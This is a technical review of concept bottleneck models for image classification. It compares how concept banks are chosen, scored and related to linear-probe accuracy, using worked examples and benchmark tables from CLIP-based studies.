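The search also beat LaBo at equal bank sizes, though often narrowly. With one concept per class, its accuracy was 63.88% on CUB, compared with 60.93% for LaBo, 87.26% on a flower dataset, compared with 80.98%, and 75.12% on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.10%. The search did not need candidates written for the task. When it selected 32 concepts for CUB from GPT-3's descriptions of ImageNet classes instead of the CUB species, accuracy was practically unchanged at 60.41%. ImageNet contains dozens of bird classes, so its pool includes many descriptions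 of plumage.

With so few concepts, a person can examine all the scores behind a decision. Yan and colleagues show examples in which changing one CLIP score by 0.03 corrects a wrong prediction.

### Selecting concepts for each image

LaBo and the learned search produce one bank for all images. *Information Maximization Perspective of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Applications to Explainable AI* (Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal) introduces CLIP-IP-OMP, which keeps a large bank and chooses a few of its concepts separately for each image. The method builds on orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), an established algorithm for writing a signal as a sum of a few vectors from a given set. Here the signal is an image's CLIP embedding z, and the vectors are the concepts' text embeddings.

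OMP starts with the remainder r equal to z. It repeats these steps until it has the desired number of concepts:

1. Choose the concept c for which the dot product c · r is largest in absolute value.
2. Recompute the weights of all chosen concepts so that their weighted sum comes as close to z as possible.
3. Subtract that sum from z to get the new remainder.

IP-OMP changes the first step. It removes from each c the part that the chosen concepts can already express and divides the dot product by the length of what is left. This selects the concept that reduces the remaining error most.

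Extending the earlier example of "striped" (0.6, 0, 0.8) and "banded" (0, 0, 1) shows the difference. A third concept, "furry", has the unit vector (0.8, 0.6, 0), and image A has the embedding (0.8, 0, 0.6). Both versions choose "striped" first because it has the highest score, 0.96. The remainder is then (0.224, 0, −0.168).

| Concept | Dot product with the remainder | Length of its new part | Dot product divided by length |
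|---|---|---|---|
| banded | −0.168 | 0.60 | −0.28 |
| furry | 0.179 | 0.88 | 0.20 |

OMP chooses "furry" next and IP-OMP chooses "banded". IP-OMP then rebuilds the image exactly, with the same weights as before, 1.33 and −0.47. This does not improve the explanation, because the negative weight on "banded" does not mean that the image lacks bands.

The "IP" in IP-OMP stands for information pursuit, which resembles the game of Twenty Questions. At each turn, it selects the question whose answer is expected to reveal most about an unknown quantity, given the answers so far. Calculating that expectation usually takes a great deal of computation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that IP-OMP's rule follows from information pursuit when the unknown quantity is the projection of the image embedding onto a random direction and the questions are the projections of the concepts onto the same direction.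 *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement* (2025) points out that this equivalence depends on simplifying assumptions. The unknown quantity is also defined without reference to the class, so the method chooses concepts that describe the embedding, whether or not they help distinguish one label from another. A separately trained linear classifier then predicts the label from the concept weights.

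In simulations with random vectors, OMP and IP-OMP recovered the correct combination almost equally often. Text embeddings of related concepts are far from random, though, and in earlier work IP-OMP did better when the vectors were strongly correlated.

The published explanation of a tiger photograph uses nine concepts. "Black and white striped fur" has a positive weight, as does "prey animal", although a tiger is a predator. "Salty flavor" and "witch" have negative weights. Chattopadhyay and colleagues interpret negatively weighted concepts as absent from the image. But they don't describe a step that removes the modality gap, so some of the negative weights may instead cancel what all text embeddings have in common. SpLiCE avoids this ambiguity by centring the embeddings and forbidding negative weights.

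Using the concept lists of Oikarinen and colleagues, CLIP-IP-OMP matched the accuracy of Label-free CBM on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Places365 with far fewer concepts per explanation. It was competitive on ImageNet but less accurate on CUB. However, the explanation sizes are not directly comparable, because CLIP-IP-OMP's is the number of concepts chosen for an image and Label-free CBM's is the number of non-zero weights for a class. Different images can also use different concepts, so checking the whole model still requires going through the full bank and the label predictor's weights for it.

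The selection requires no training, but choosing 50 concepts for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images took about 40 hours on one graphics card, or roughly a tenth of a second per image. Choosing ten per image took about 6 hours. A single training run of Label-free CBM took about 50 hours on the same card.

*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) adds a hierarchy of concepts to OMP. Plain OMP can choose both "animal" and "vehicle" for one photograph. The hierarchical version starts at the top and at each step considers only the children of the concept it chose last. Because an early mistake would put every later choice in the wrong branch, the search keeps several partial paths and drops those with the largest remainders.

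The vectors in this bank are differences between a child and its parent. A cat is then the sum

cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

in which everything but "cat" cancels. Without the differences, the shortest description of a cat photograph would be the single concept "cat". The vectors come from images and not from text. Each class vector is the average CLIP embedding of the class's training images, and each parent is the average of its children, so the method needs class labels to build its bank.

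On ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the search found the correct path more accurately than OMP and other interpretable methods, though this measure favours the search somewhat because it only considers valid paths. It also classified ImageNet images more accurately than those methods when there were few training images per class. The vector for "polar bear" minus "bear", which Nguyen and colleagues suggest might stand for white fur, contains whatever separates the two averages, including snow in the background. The last step of each complete path identifies the class, so the explanation places the animal in a taxonomy without describing its appearance.

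*AnyBottle* applies a similar greedy step to directions from a sparse autoencoder instead of text vectors.

### Scoring a whole list before training

Tapli and colleagues propose a way to compare entire concept lists before training a CBM. For each image, a vision-language model scores every concept, and the scores are standardised as s′. The method keeps the 100 highest and turns them into shares that add up to one:

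p_j = exp(s′_j) / Σᵢ exp(s′ᵢ)

The entropy of the shares is

H = −Σ p_j log p_j

and the measure is its average over all images. Low entropy means that a few concepts stand out for each image, which Tapli and colleagues take as a sign that the list suits the dataset. The maximum is log 100, or 4.605, when all 100 concepts have equal shares. Raising e to the power H gives the number of equally strong concepts that would produce the same entropy. A second version averages the scores over each class before computing the entropy, to test whether the concepts suit the labels as well as the images.

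Each list is cut to 100 concepts because longer lists can reach higher entropies. The list for ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, has 4,751 concepts, and the one for CUB has 370. Keeping 10 or 250 concepts instead of 100 did not change the ranking of the lists on ImageNet100.

Tapli and colleagues tested three kinds of list: relevant concepts, irrelevant words, and random strings of letters. The relevant concepts came from GPT-3 for ImageNet100 and from the human-written attributes for CUB, and the irrelevant words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law. The main results use SAIL, a vision-language model whose scores vary more widely than CLIP's. The table gives the entropies for both models.

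| Concept list | ImageNet100, SAIL | ImageNet100, CLIP | CUB, SAIL | CUB, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.660 | 4.479 | 4.305 | 4.456 |
| Roman law | 4.504 | 4.480 | 4.491 | 4.422 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.555 | 4.553 | 4.542 |

With SAIL on ImageNet100, the entropy of the relevant list corresponds to about 39 equally strong concepts, compared with 90 for Roman law and 96 for random strings. The class version gives similar results, with entropies of 3.738, 4.545 and 4.579. On CUB, the gap is much smaller, and the three lists correspond to about 74, 89 and 95 concepts. Even good attributes can produce a small gap on CUB, because every image shows a bird and many birds share the same wing colours and beak shapes, so dozens of attributes can fit one photograph.

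The length of the list still affects the entropy despite the cut-off. The top 100 are 2% of the 4,751 entries in the ImageNet100 list but 27% of the 370 in the CUB list. If an image's scores were independent random draws from a normal distribution, the entropy would be about 4.52 for the ImageNet100 list and about 4.42 for the CUB list, because the top 100 scores in a shorter list are more spread out. Some of the CUB attributes' advantage over the 2,500 random strings may therefore come from the shorter list.

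With CLIP, the measure fails to separate relevant concepts from Roman law concepts. The two lists score almost the same on ImageNet100, and the Roman law list scores better on CUB. Tapli and colleagues write that relevant concepts have the lowest entropy for all models and datasets, but this is not true in their own results for CLIP or, on two of the three datasets, for a model called FLAIR. They acknowledge that no single threshold works across vision-language models, so a value such as 4.4 means little by itself. Even comparing two lists is informative only if the measure separates good concepts from bad ones with the model used.

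Low entropy also does not guarantee a readable bank. A list of class names would probably score very well because one name would stand out for each image, but Oikarinen and colleagues use their second filter to remove such names.

Tapli and colleagues also tried using the measure to clean up a list that was three-quarters CUB attributes and one-quarter random strings. They repeatedly removed the concept whose removal lowered the entropy most. Of the concepts removed, 17.9% were random strings, compared with 13.7% when they removed concepts at random. Random removal should have given about 25%, because the strings made up a quarter of the list. Either the percentages measure something else or the entropy rule removed fewer strings than chance would.

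## How the available concepts limit the label predictor

The choice of concept vectors also fixes which label predictors are possible. The label predictor's output, WCz + b, is linear in the embedding z. If w is the row of W for one class, the weights that this class places on the embedding are

Cᵀw = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k

which is a sum of multiples of the concept vectors. A linear probe can give the class any weight vector v, but a CBM can only use vectors in the span of its bank. If part of v lies outside the span, no choice of w can supply it.

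Suppose the ideal weights for a class are (1, 1, 2) and the bank holds two concepts, (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Both have a zero in the third position, so every combination of them does too. The closest the CBM can come is

0.25 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1, 1, 0)

If the three embedding features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the ideal output has a variance of 1² + 1² + 2² = 6. The CBM's output keeps 2 of that 6.

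Real features are correlated, which reduces the loss from missing concepts but makes the weights misleading. Suppose the third feature has a correlation of 0.5 with the first and none with the second. The first feature then partly predicts the third, and the best available weights become (2, 1, 0). The ideal output now has a variance of 8, of which the CBM loses only 3. But the weight on the first concept rises from 0.25 to 1.25 because that concept now stands in for one that the bank lacks, so someone reading the weights would overestimate its importance by a factor of five.

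In some cases the bottleneck loses nothing. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, consider embeddings that all lie in a subspace of m dimensions. Let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors that span this subspace, and let V be the weight matrix of the original linear classifier. If CU has rank m, which takes at least m concepts, the label predictor

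W = VU(CU)⁺

gives exactly the original outputs. The pseudoinverse (CU)⁺ recovers the embedding's position in the subspace from the scores, U turns that position back into the embedding, and V classifies it. A bank therefore only has to cover the directions in which the embeddings of the task vary. The proof concerns random vectors, but the algebra holds for any bank that meets the rank condition, whatever its concepts are called.

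Matching the labels is easier than matching the outputs. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the outputs equally and leaves the prediction unchanged, so only the differences between the classes' weights need to lie in the span of the concept vectors. With N classes, these differences span at most N − 1 dimensions. Telling benign from malignant lesions takes one dimension, while CIFAR-100 can take up to 99 and CUB up to 199. A smaller bank may still give the right label for most images, since the label depends only on which output is largest.

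### The extra cost of sparsity

A label predictor with n non-zero weights per class confines each class to the span of n concept vectors, although different classes can use different ones. In the example with uncorrelated features, a predictor allowed only one concept would use the second, with a weight of 1.4. The result, (0.84, 1.12, 0), keeps 1.96 units of variance, almost as much as both concepts together, while the first concept alone would keep 1. Sparsity loses little variance when one concept vector already points in nearly the right direction, and more when the right direction is a mixture of many concept vectors.

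The elastic net also penalizes large weights. If the second concept were (0.995, 0.1, 0), almost parallel to the first, the two would still span the same plane, but reaching (1, 1, 0) would take weights of about −9 and 10, which the penalty discourages. A bank full of near-synonyms may therefore span directions that the fitted predictor hardly uses.

Oikarinen and colleagues report the figures needed to estimate how much the concept bank and sparsity each reduce accuracy. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of final layers fitted to the embeddings and to the concept scores.

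| Dataset | Embeddings, dense | Embeddings, sparse | Concepts, dense | Concepts, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.80 | 82.96 | 87.50 | 86.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.10 | 58.34 | 67.93 | 65.13 |
| CUB | 76.70 | 75.96 | 74.25 | 74.31 |
| Places365 | 48.56 | 38.46 | 48.25 | 43.68 |
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.35 | 74.09 | 71.95 |

With dense layers, inserting the concepts lowers accuracy by 0.3 to 2.5 points. Making the CBM sparse lowers it by another 1.1 to 4.6 points on every dataset except CUB, where the dense version overfits.

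Oikarinen and colleagues compare the two sparse models and conclude that the CBM does not reduce accuracy, but the CBM is 1.7 points worse on CUB and 2.4 points worse on ImageNet. It is 3.4 to 6.8 points better on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Places365, the three datasets whose classes the backbone had not learned. On these datasets, a few concept vectors, each combining many features, work better than a few raw features.

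The ImageNet bank has 4,505 concepts and the embeddings have 2,048 dimensions, so the concept vectors can span the whole space if they are varied enough. The two-point loss with a dense layer therefore probably comes more from near-parallel vectors and imperfect fitting than from missing directions.

The dense model is also almost impossible to interpret. For one photograph of a poodle, the ten concepts that contributed most accounted for almost none of the decision, and about 4,500 others accounted for the rest. The sparse ImageNet model uses 34,550 of its 4.5 million possible weights.

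### Measuring completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a measure of how much of a model's accuracy a set of concepts can support. The completeness of the set is

η = (A_C − A₀) / (A_f − A₀)

where A_f is the accuracy of the original model, A₀ is the accuracy of random guessing and A_C is the best accuracy that anyone can reach from the concept scores alone. A value of 1 means that the scores are enough to match the original model, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing.

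To estimate A_C, Yeh and colleagues train a two-layer network with 500 hidden units to turn the scores back into an embedding, then apply the original model's remaining layers unchanged. Keeping these layers ties the measure to the model under study and saves training time. The result can be higher than a CBM's accuracy would suggest, because the network can use patterns in the scores that a linear label predictor cannot.

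A concept's effect on completeness can depend on which other concepts are in the bank. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a label that depends on whether an odd number of m independent yes-or-no properties are present. Completeness is 1 with all m concepts but drops to 0 if any one is missing, because the best guess is then right only half the time. A linear label predictor could not compute this label even with all m concepts.

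Yuksekgonul and colleagues do not report completeness, but their results allow a lower estimate, since a sparse linear predictor cannot beat the best possible one. On CIFAR-100, the original model reaches 0.701, 170 concepts learned from example images reach 0.520, and guessing gives 0.01. The estimate is

(0.520 − 0.01) / (0.701 − 0.01) ≈ 0.74

The table repeats the calculation for their other results. The two skin-lesion tasks use the area under the ROC curve instead of accuracy, so random guessing scores 0.5.

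| Task | Bank | Original model | CBM | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 170 from images | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 206 from text | 0.888 | 0.833 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 170 from images | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | 527 from text | 0.701 | 0.600 | 0.85 |
| CUB | 112 from images | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.96 |
| HAM10000 | 8 from images | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.97 |
| ISIC | 8 from images | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.74 |

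With the same backbone, the same eight concepts give 0.97 on HAM10000 but 0.74 on ISIC, so completeness depends on the task as well as the bank and the backbone.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute the gap on CIFAR-100 to a concept bank that is not expressive enough for the dataset's finer classes. The number of concepts is probably not the problem, because the bank has 170 independent vectors and the differences between 100 classes span at most 99 dimensions. The vectors may instead miss the directions that separate the classes, or capture them only with weights that the penalty discourages. On CUB, 112 concepts cannot in general reproduce the outputs of a 200-class classifier, yet a predictor that uses them is almost as accurate.

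Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues, in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, confirmed that the conversion preserves performance and needs no labelled concepts, but could not confirm a separate claim about editing the model. For CIFAR-100, "preserves" overstates the result unless one adds a residual predictor, which bypasses the concepts.

The figures in the table come from the final version of the Post-hoc CBM paper. Later papers quote an earlier version, in which the text bank reached 56.0% on CIFAR-100 instead of 60.0%, so they exaggerate their own improvements. With the final figure, LaBo (Yang and colleagues' system) leads the text bank by 9.1 points instead of 13.1, and Label-free CBM leads it by 5.1 instead of 9.1.

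The reference models also differ on CUB. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report 61.2% accuracy for theirs and Oikarinen and colleagues report 76.7%, although both took a ResNet-18 trained on CUB from the same public collection. Label-free CBM's 74.3% therefore looks much better than Post-hoc CBM's 58.8%, but their completeness is nearly the same, at 0.97 and 0.96.

### Better concepts or more concepts

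On both CIFAR datasets, with the same backbone, the label predictor is more accurate with the text bank than with the bank learned from images. On CIFAR-100, this may be due to the text bank's size rather than better concept vectors, because it is three times as large and a larger bank can span more of the embedding space.

Bank size explains less of the accuracy gain on CIFAR-10, where the text bank has only 36 more concepts and accuracy is 5.6 points higher. But the banks also differ in topic. Yuksekgonul and colleagues looked up the text concepts for the class names, whereas the other bank's 170 concepts come from a general collection that includes settings such as snow and image qualities such as blurriness. On COCO-Stuff, a text bank almost five times as large raised mean average precision only from 0.741 to 0.755. Isolating the effect of text would require both kinds of vector for the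 same concept names.

Later methods tested larger banks on CIFAR-100 with the same backbone, a CLIP ResNet-50 whose linear probe reaches 70.1%.

| Bank | Concepts | Accuracy (%) | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM, from images | 170 | 52.0 | 0.74 |
| Post-hoc CBM, from text | 527 | 60.0 | 0.85 |
| Label-free CBM, sparse | 824 | 65.1 | 0.93 |
| Label-free CBM, dense | 824 | 67.9 | 0.97 |
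| LaBo, 50 per class | 5,000 | 69.1 | 0.99 |

Accuracy rises with the number of concepts, but the way the label predictor is fitted changes too. Label-free CBM gains 2.8 points from a dense layer without any new concepts. The concept source also changes from ConceptNet to GPT-3 in the step from 527 to 824 concepts, though this probably matters little here, since Oikarinen and colleagues still got 63.6% when they used ConceptNet in their own method.

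Yan and colleagues kept more of the setup fixed. They used the same CLIP model and a linear label predictor throughout, and varied the number and source of concepts. The table shows percentage accuracy on CUB for the dataset's own attribute names and for concepts that their learned search selected from GPT-3's descriptions.

| Concepts | CUB attribute names | Learned search |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.64 | 31.67 |
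| 16 | 26.41 | 48.55 |
| 32 | 28.69 | 60.27 |
| 312 | 52.60 | 65.17 |

Doubling the searched bank from 16 to 32 concepts raises accuracy by 11.7 points, while the next 280 concepts add only 4.9. The choice of concepts matters at every size. With 32 concepts, the searched bank is more accurate than the full list of 312 attribute names. The comparison at small sizes is somewhat unfair to the CUB attributes, because Yan and colleagues chose the subsets by the total confidence of the human labels over all images, which presumably favours common attributes that many species share.

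They describe the 32 searched concepts as nearly matching the accuracy of 10,000 unselected ones. Using the same CLIP model on CUB, Yang and colleagues got 71.8% with LaBo, 11.5 points more than the 32 concepts, and 75.5% with a linear probe. Differences in training may explain some of that gap, but the 32 concepts still seem to leave out a good deal of usable information.

A small bank loses information partly because K scores can capture at most K dimensions of the embedding, whichever concepts it contains. To measure this part of the loss, Yan and colleagues also trained a reference model that replaces the K concept vectors with K unrestricted vectors learned from the labels. The gap between this model and a CBM with K concepts measures the additional loss from restricting the vectors to named concepts. Yan and colleagues found the searched concepts competitive with image features when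 K is large, but random words do equally well at 512 concepts.

### When training images are scarce

Restricting the weights can improve accuracy when there is too little data to learn them freely. Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with linear probes on eleven datasets. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training images per class | Linear probe | LaBo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.69 | 63.35 |
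| 2 | 65.13 | 68.10 |
| 4 | 72.33 | 72.08 |
| 8 | 77.38 | 76.19 |
| 16 | 81.53 | 79.11 |
| All | 87.38 | 85.72 |

LaBo leads the linear probe by 11.7 points with one image per class but falls behind from four images onwards. Most of the early lead probably comes from language, not the bottleneck. LaBo starts training with larger weights between each class and the concepts GPT-3 wrote for it, so unlike the linear probe, it has information about each class before it processes any images.

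CLIP's own classification from class names is a harder baseline to beat. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) measured its average accuracy at 69.7% on the same eleven datasets, using the same CLIP model and no training images. That is higher than LaBo's accuracy with one or two training images per class.

A larger bank also helps more when data is scarce, though we would expect the opposite if a narrow bottleneck were preventing overfitting. With one image per class, going from 1 to 50 concepts per class raises LaBo's accuracy from 41.9% to 63.0%. With all the images, accuracy rises from 79.0% to 85.7%, and five concepts per class already give 83.8%.

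LaBo restricts its label predictor more than the span of its concept bank does. Yang and colleagues apply a softmax over the concepts, so each class's weights are positive and sum to one. A class's weight vector is then a weighted average of concept vectors. This means LaBo can't use a bird's red head to lower the output for curlew, only to raise the outputs for species with red heads. Even so, when trained on all the images, it comes within 1.7 points of the linear probe on average, and the two are practically equal on ImageNet.

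### Choosing concepts to cover the embeddings

If missing directions cause part of the loss, selecting concepts that cover the embeddings should reduce it. Gong and colleagues built their method, PCBM-ReD, around this idea:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings to find directions that the encoder uses.
2. Have a multimodal language model describe the images that score highest on each direction, and summarise the descriptions as candidate concepts.
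3. Have a language model score the candidates, and discard those that are not visible, do not help to distinguish the classes or describe only the background.
4. Build the bank greedily. At each step, add the concept whose text vector most reduces the error in rebuilding a sample of image embeddings from the bank, and skip any concept that the bank already spans.

The method then writes each image embedding as a sparse sum of concept vectors, discards the remainder and trains a linear layer on the sum. The table compares its accuracy with those of the linear probe and LaBo, all using the same CLIP model.

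| Dataset | Linear probe | LaBo | PCBM-ReD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.90 | 83.97 | 84.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.48 | 86.04 | 87.27 |
| CUB | 84.54 | 81.90 | 84.80 |
| Textures | 81.68 | 77.30 | 81.44 |
| HAM10000 | 83.18 | 81.39 | 81.39 |
| Satellite images | 94.98 | 91.22 | 93.31 |
| Average of all eleven | 87.38 | 85.72 | 86.97 |

PCBM-ReD reduces the average gap to the probe from 1.7 to 0.4 points. The improvement is largest on textures and absent on HAM10000. When CLIP classifies images using class names, its average accuracy is 69.73% with the rebuilt embeddings and 69.69% with the originals.

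These results fit the idea that coverage matters, but they do not isolate its effect, because Gong and colleagues also changed how the scores are computed and dropped LaBo's restriction to positive weights. The sparse sum can use different concepts for each image, so the whole model is no longer linear in z. Low rebuilding error also does not guarantee accuracy, because the error depends mostly on the directions in which images vary widely, and the difference between two similar species may lie in a direction with little variance.

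### Separating the bank from the backbone

Published CBMs that are compared with each other often differ in both backbone and concept bank. Tapli and colleagues kept one list of GPT-3 concepts for ImageNet100 and varied the backbone and the vision-language model that provides the target score for each concept. A small network learns to predict these scores from the backbone's embedding z, and a sparse linear label predictor uses the predicted scores. The network includes a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so that the two stages do not reduce to a single linear classifier on z.

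The table gives accuracy in per cent. Franca and Perception Encoder are recent image encoders, and SigLIP is a vision-language model similar to CLIP.

| Source of the target scores | ResNet-50 | DINOv2 | Franca | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear probe) | 91.30 | 92.72 | 94.10 | 96.56 |
| CLIP | 89.16 | 92.22 | 93.66 | 95.84 |
| SAIL | 85.56 | 89.28 | 88.40 | 93.56 |
| FLAIR | 87.00 | 89.68 | 90.08 | 93.84 |
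| SigLIP | 90.12 | 91.74 | 93.68 | 96.14 |

With a given vision-language model, the choice of backbone changes accuracy by 6 to 8 points. The accuracy of the linear probe, which uses no concepts, changes by 5.3 points, so most of this difference comes from better embeddings. With a given backbone, the choice of vision-language model changes accuracy by 2.6 to 5.3 points, even though the concept names stay the same. The best vision-language model comes within 0.4 to 1.2 points of the probe.

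SAIL gives the lowest accuracy with every backbone. Yet in the entropy test on ImageNet100, its scores most clearly distinguished relevant concepts from Roman law concepts and random strings. The scores that best reflect whether a concept list suits the images therefore do not give the highest accuracy.

The backbone also affects the paper's comparison with earlier CBMs. On Places365, Tapli and colleagues report 54.64%, compared with 43.68% for Label-free CBM, but their result relies on the Perception Encoder. With SAIL's scores and a ResNet-50, the backbone Label-free CBM uses, their method reaches only 35.44%. On CIFAR-100, they report 92.50%, compared with 65.13% for Label-free CBM, but even a linear probe on Label-free CBM's backbone reaches only 70.1%.

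### Learning from the linear probe

Tapli and colleagues narrow the remaining gap by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. Here the linear probe is the teacher, and the label predictor learns from the probe's outputs as well as from the true labels. In its standard form, the additional loss for one image is

T² Σ p_y log(p_y / q_y)

where p_y and q_y are the probabilities that the probe and the CBM give to class y after dividing their outputs by a temperature T, which is 2 or 4 here. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so that the less likely classes count for more. For a photograph of a curlew, the true label identifies only the right species, while the probe's probabilities might also show that a godwit is a more plausible mistake than a woodpecker.

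An ablation on ImageNet100 separates the effect of distillation from that of the ReLU. The backbone is a ResNet-50, whose linear probe reaches 91.30%, and the target scores come from SAIL.

| Network that predicts the scores | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96 | 90.37 |
| With ReLU | 82.27 | 85.56 |

Distillation changes only the label predictor's weights and cannot add a direction to the bank. Yet in the linear model, it recovers 2.4 of the 3.3 points between the CBM and the probe. Most of that gap must therefore come from how the label predictor was fitted, not from missing concepts. This is plausible because the bank has more concepts (4,751) than the embeddings have dimensions (2,048).

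With the ReLU, distillation recovers 3.3 points of the 9.0-point gap. On Places365, distillation raises accuracy from 33.64% to 35.44%, while the probe reaches 47.33%. A better-fitted label predictor evidently does not close these gaps. The predicted scores may lack some of the embedding's label information, or the sparse linear layer may be unable to use it.

The probe uses the full embedding and has no access to the concept names. Training the label predictor to imitate the probe can therefore reward it for using any pattern in the scores that helps identify the class, even if the names do not explain that pattern. Tapli and colleagues found that the highest-scoring concepts in their distilled models looked relevant, but they leave open whether the scores also carry label information that the names do not describe.

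## Why random words can match chosen concepts

If a concept bank affects accuracy mainly through the directions it spans, the meanings of its concepts may hardly matter. Yan and colleagues tested this on CUB by replacing GPT-3's bird attributes with random concepts, each made of one to five words drawn from the whole English vocabulary. With 512 concepts, the random words identified the birds as accurately as the GPT-3 attributes did. Their accuracy dropped only slightly with 256 concepts, but with 64 the random words were much less accurate than the GPT-3 attributes.

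The two banks were equally good when each had 512 concepts, which is also the number of dimensions in the embeddings of ViT-B/32, the CLIP model in this experiment.

Yan and colleagues also tried phrases made of one to three random colours and the word "wings". These did worse than random words in large banks but better in small ones. Meaning therefore seems to help when concepts are few, since wing colour distinguishes some birds. The gap at 64 concepts may exaggerate this effect, because the learned search appears to have picked the GPT-3 attributes using the class labels, while nobody selected the random words.

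### Nearly orthogonal vectors

Yan and colleagues suggest that the embeddings of random texts are nearly orthogonal (at right angles to one another). In 512 dimensions, 512 orthogonal unit vectors form a complete set of axes. The scores are then the coordinates of the image embedding along those axes, so they keep all the information in the embedding.

The conclusion holds without orthogonality, which CLIP's text vectors probably lack. They lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts tend to have cosines well above zero. By the rank condition given earlier, any 512 linearly independent vectors are enough to reproduce any linear probe.

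A classifier needs large weights to use the small differences between near-parallel concept vectors, and ordinary training may stop before it reaches those weights. Phrases such as "red wings" and "yellow wings" have similar embeddings, which would explain why a large bank of wing phrases does worse than random words even if it spans as many dimensions.

### A bound for random concept vectors

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove how closely a random bank can imitate a linear probe. Take one output of the probe, w · z + b. The bank has k concept vectors, and every entry of every vector is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. For each bank, the label predictor uses the weights and bias that bring its output closest to the probe's. The mean squared error that remains, averaged over all random banks, is E, and

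E ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² when k < d

E = 0 when k ≥ d

Here λ_max is the largest variance that the embeddings have in any direction, and ‖w‖ is the length of the probe's weight vector. The proof has four steps:

1. If the label predictor has weights u, its output differs from the probe's by (w − Cᵀu) · z plus a constant. The bias can cancel the average difference, so only the variance of (w − Cᵀu) · z remains.
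2. That variance is at most λ_max times the squared length of w − Cᵀu. The best choice of u makes this vector as short as possible, and its length is then the distance from w to the span of the bank.
3. Normally distributed vectors favour no direction, so their span is a completely random k-dimensional subspace. The average distance stays the same if one instead fixes the subspace as the first k axes and rotates w at random.
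4. After a random rotation, each of the d coordinates of w has an average square of ‖w‖²/d. The bank can match the first k coordinates but not the other d − k, which leaves (1 − k/d) ‖w‖².

When k reaches d, the random vectors span the whole space with probability one, and nothing is left over.

In the earlier example with three uncorrelated features of variance 1, the ideal weights were (1, 1, 2), with a squared length of 6. For two random concepts the bound is

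1 × (1 − 2/3) × 6 = 2

The two concepts in that example lost 4 of the 6 units of variance. Two random vectors would lose 2 on average, though about 18% of random pairs would lose more than 4. A single well-chosen concept pointing along (1, 1, 2) would lose nothing, while a single random one would lose 4 on average. Choosing concepts well therefore matters most in small banks.

The bound falls linearly as k grows, so at half the dimensions it still allows half the maximum error. Yan and colleagues lost much less than that with 256 random words, probably because the bound assumes that the embeddings vary as much along every direction as along the most variable one. If 512-dimensional embeddings vary along only 100 dimensions, for example, the subspace argument shows that 100 random vectors are enough to copy the probe exactly, but the bound still allows about 80% of the maximum error. Squared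 error also counts small errors in the probe's output that don't change the predicted class.

The theorem leaves out some features of a working CBM, since it assumes normally distributed vectors instead of the text embeddings of random words and puts no penalty on the label predictor's weights. Experiments still show much the same pattern. When Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the banks of trained post-hoc CBMs with random matrices of the same size, accuracy approached that of the classifier without a bottleneck as the number of random concepts grew. At equal size, the trained banks were only marginally better. The researchers conclude that accuracy does not adequately measure whether the concepts are meaningful.

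### Does a linear model ignore its concepts?

Tapli and colleagues argue that a fully linear CBM ignores its concept layer. The class outputs are WCz + b, and the product WC is a single matrix, so the model is a linear classifier on the embedding z. They call this the linearity problem. They trained one linear CBM on ImageNet100 with 2,500 random strings, such as "psybxtfoxqxlw", and another with terms from an article on Roman law, such as "jurisprudentes". Both exceeded 85% accuracy. On ImageNet100 and Places365, replacing GPT-3's concepts with random strings made almost no difference to the linear models.

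Although WC is always a single matrix, C limits which matrices it can equal, so a linear CBM's accuracy can still depend on its bank. If C spans the embedding space and W is dense, the concept names do not affect the accuracy the model can reach. With 2,500 strings and 2,048-dimensional embeddings, there were enough concepts for C to span the space, though that alone does not guarantee it did. By contrast, with only 32 concepts, the linear models that Yan and colleagues trained on CUB ranged from 18.0% to 60.3% accuracy, depending on the bank.

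The linear model computes every prediction from the concept scores, so it is also misleading to say that it bypasses its concepts. If a person changes a score, the output still changes. But nothing guarantees that the scores work because of what their names mean.

Tapli and colleagues address this problem with the ReLU in the network that predicts the scores, which makes the encoder non-linear. With this encoder, replacing GPT-3's concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points and made it vary more between training runs. They take this as evidence that the model now depends on its concepts, and they recommend testing every new CBM with irrelevant concepts in the same way.

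The test does show that the choice of concepts affects this model's accuracy. It doesn't show that the scores mean what their names say. Leaving out constants, the non-linear encoder computes

s = B · ReLU(Az)

with two learned matrices A and B. The class outputs are then WB · ReLU(Az), and WB merges into one matrix just as WC did. The model is still a linear classifier, but on the hidden features ReLU(Az) instead of on z. Training shapes those features to predict the scores that a vision-language model gives to each concept. Scores for random strings probably depend less on what the image shows, so the hidden features retain less information about the class.

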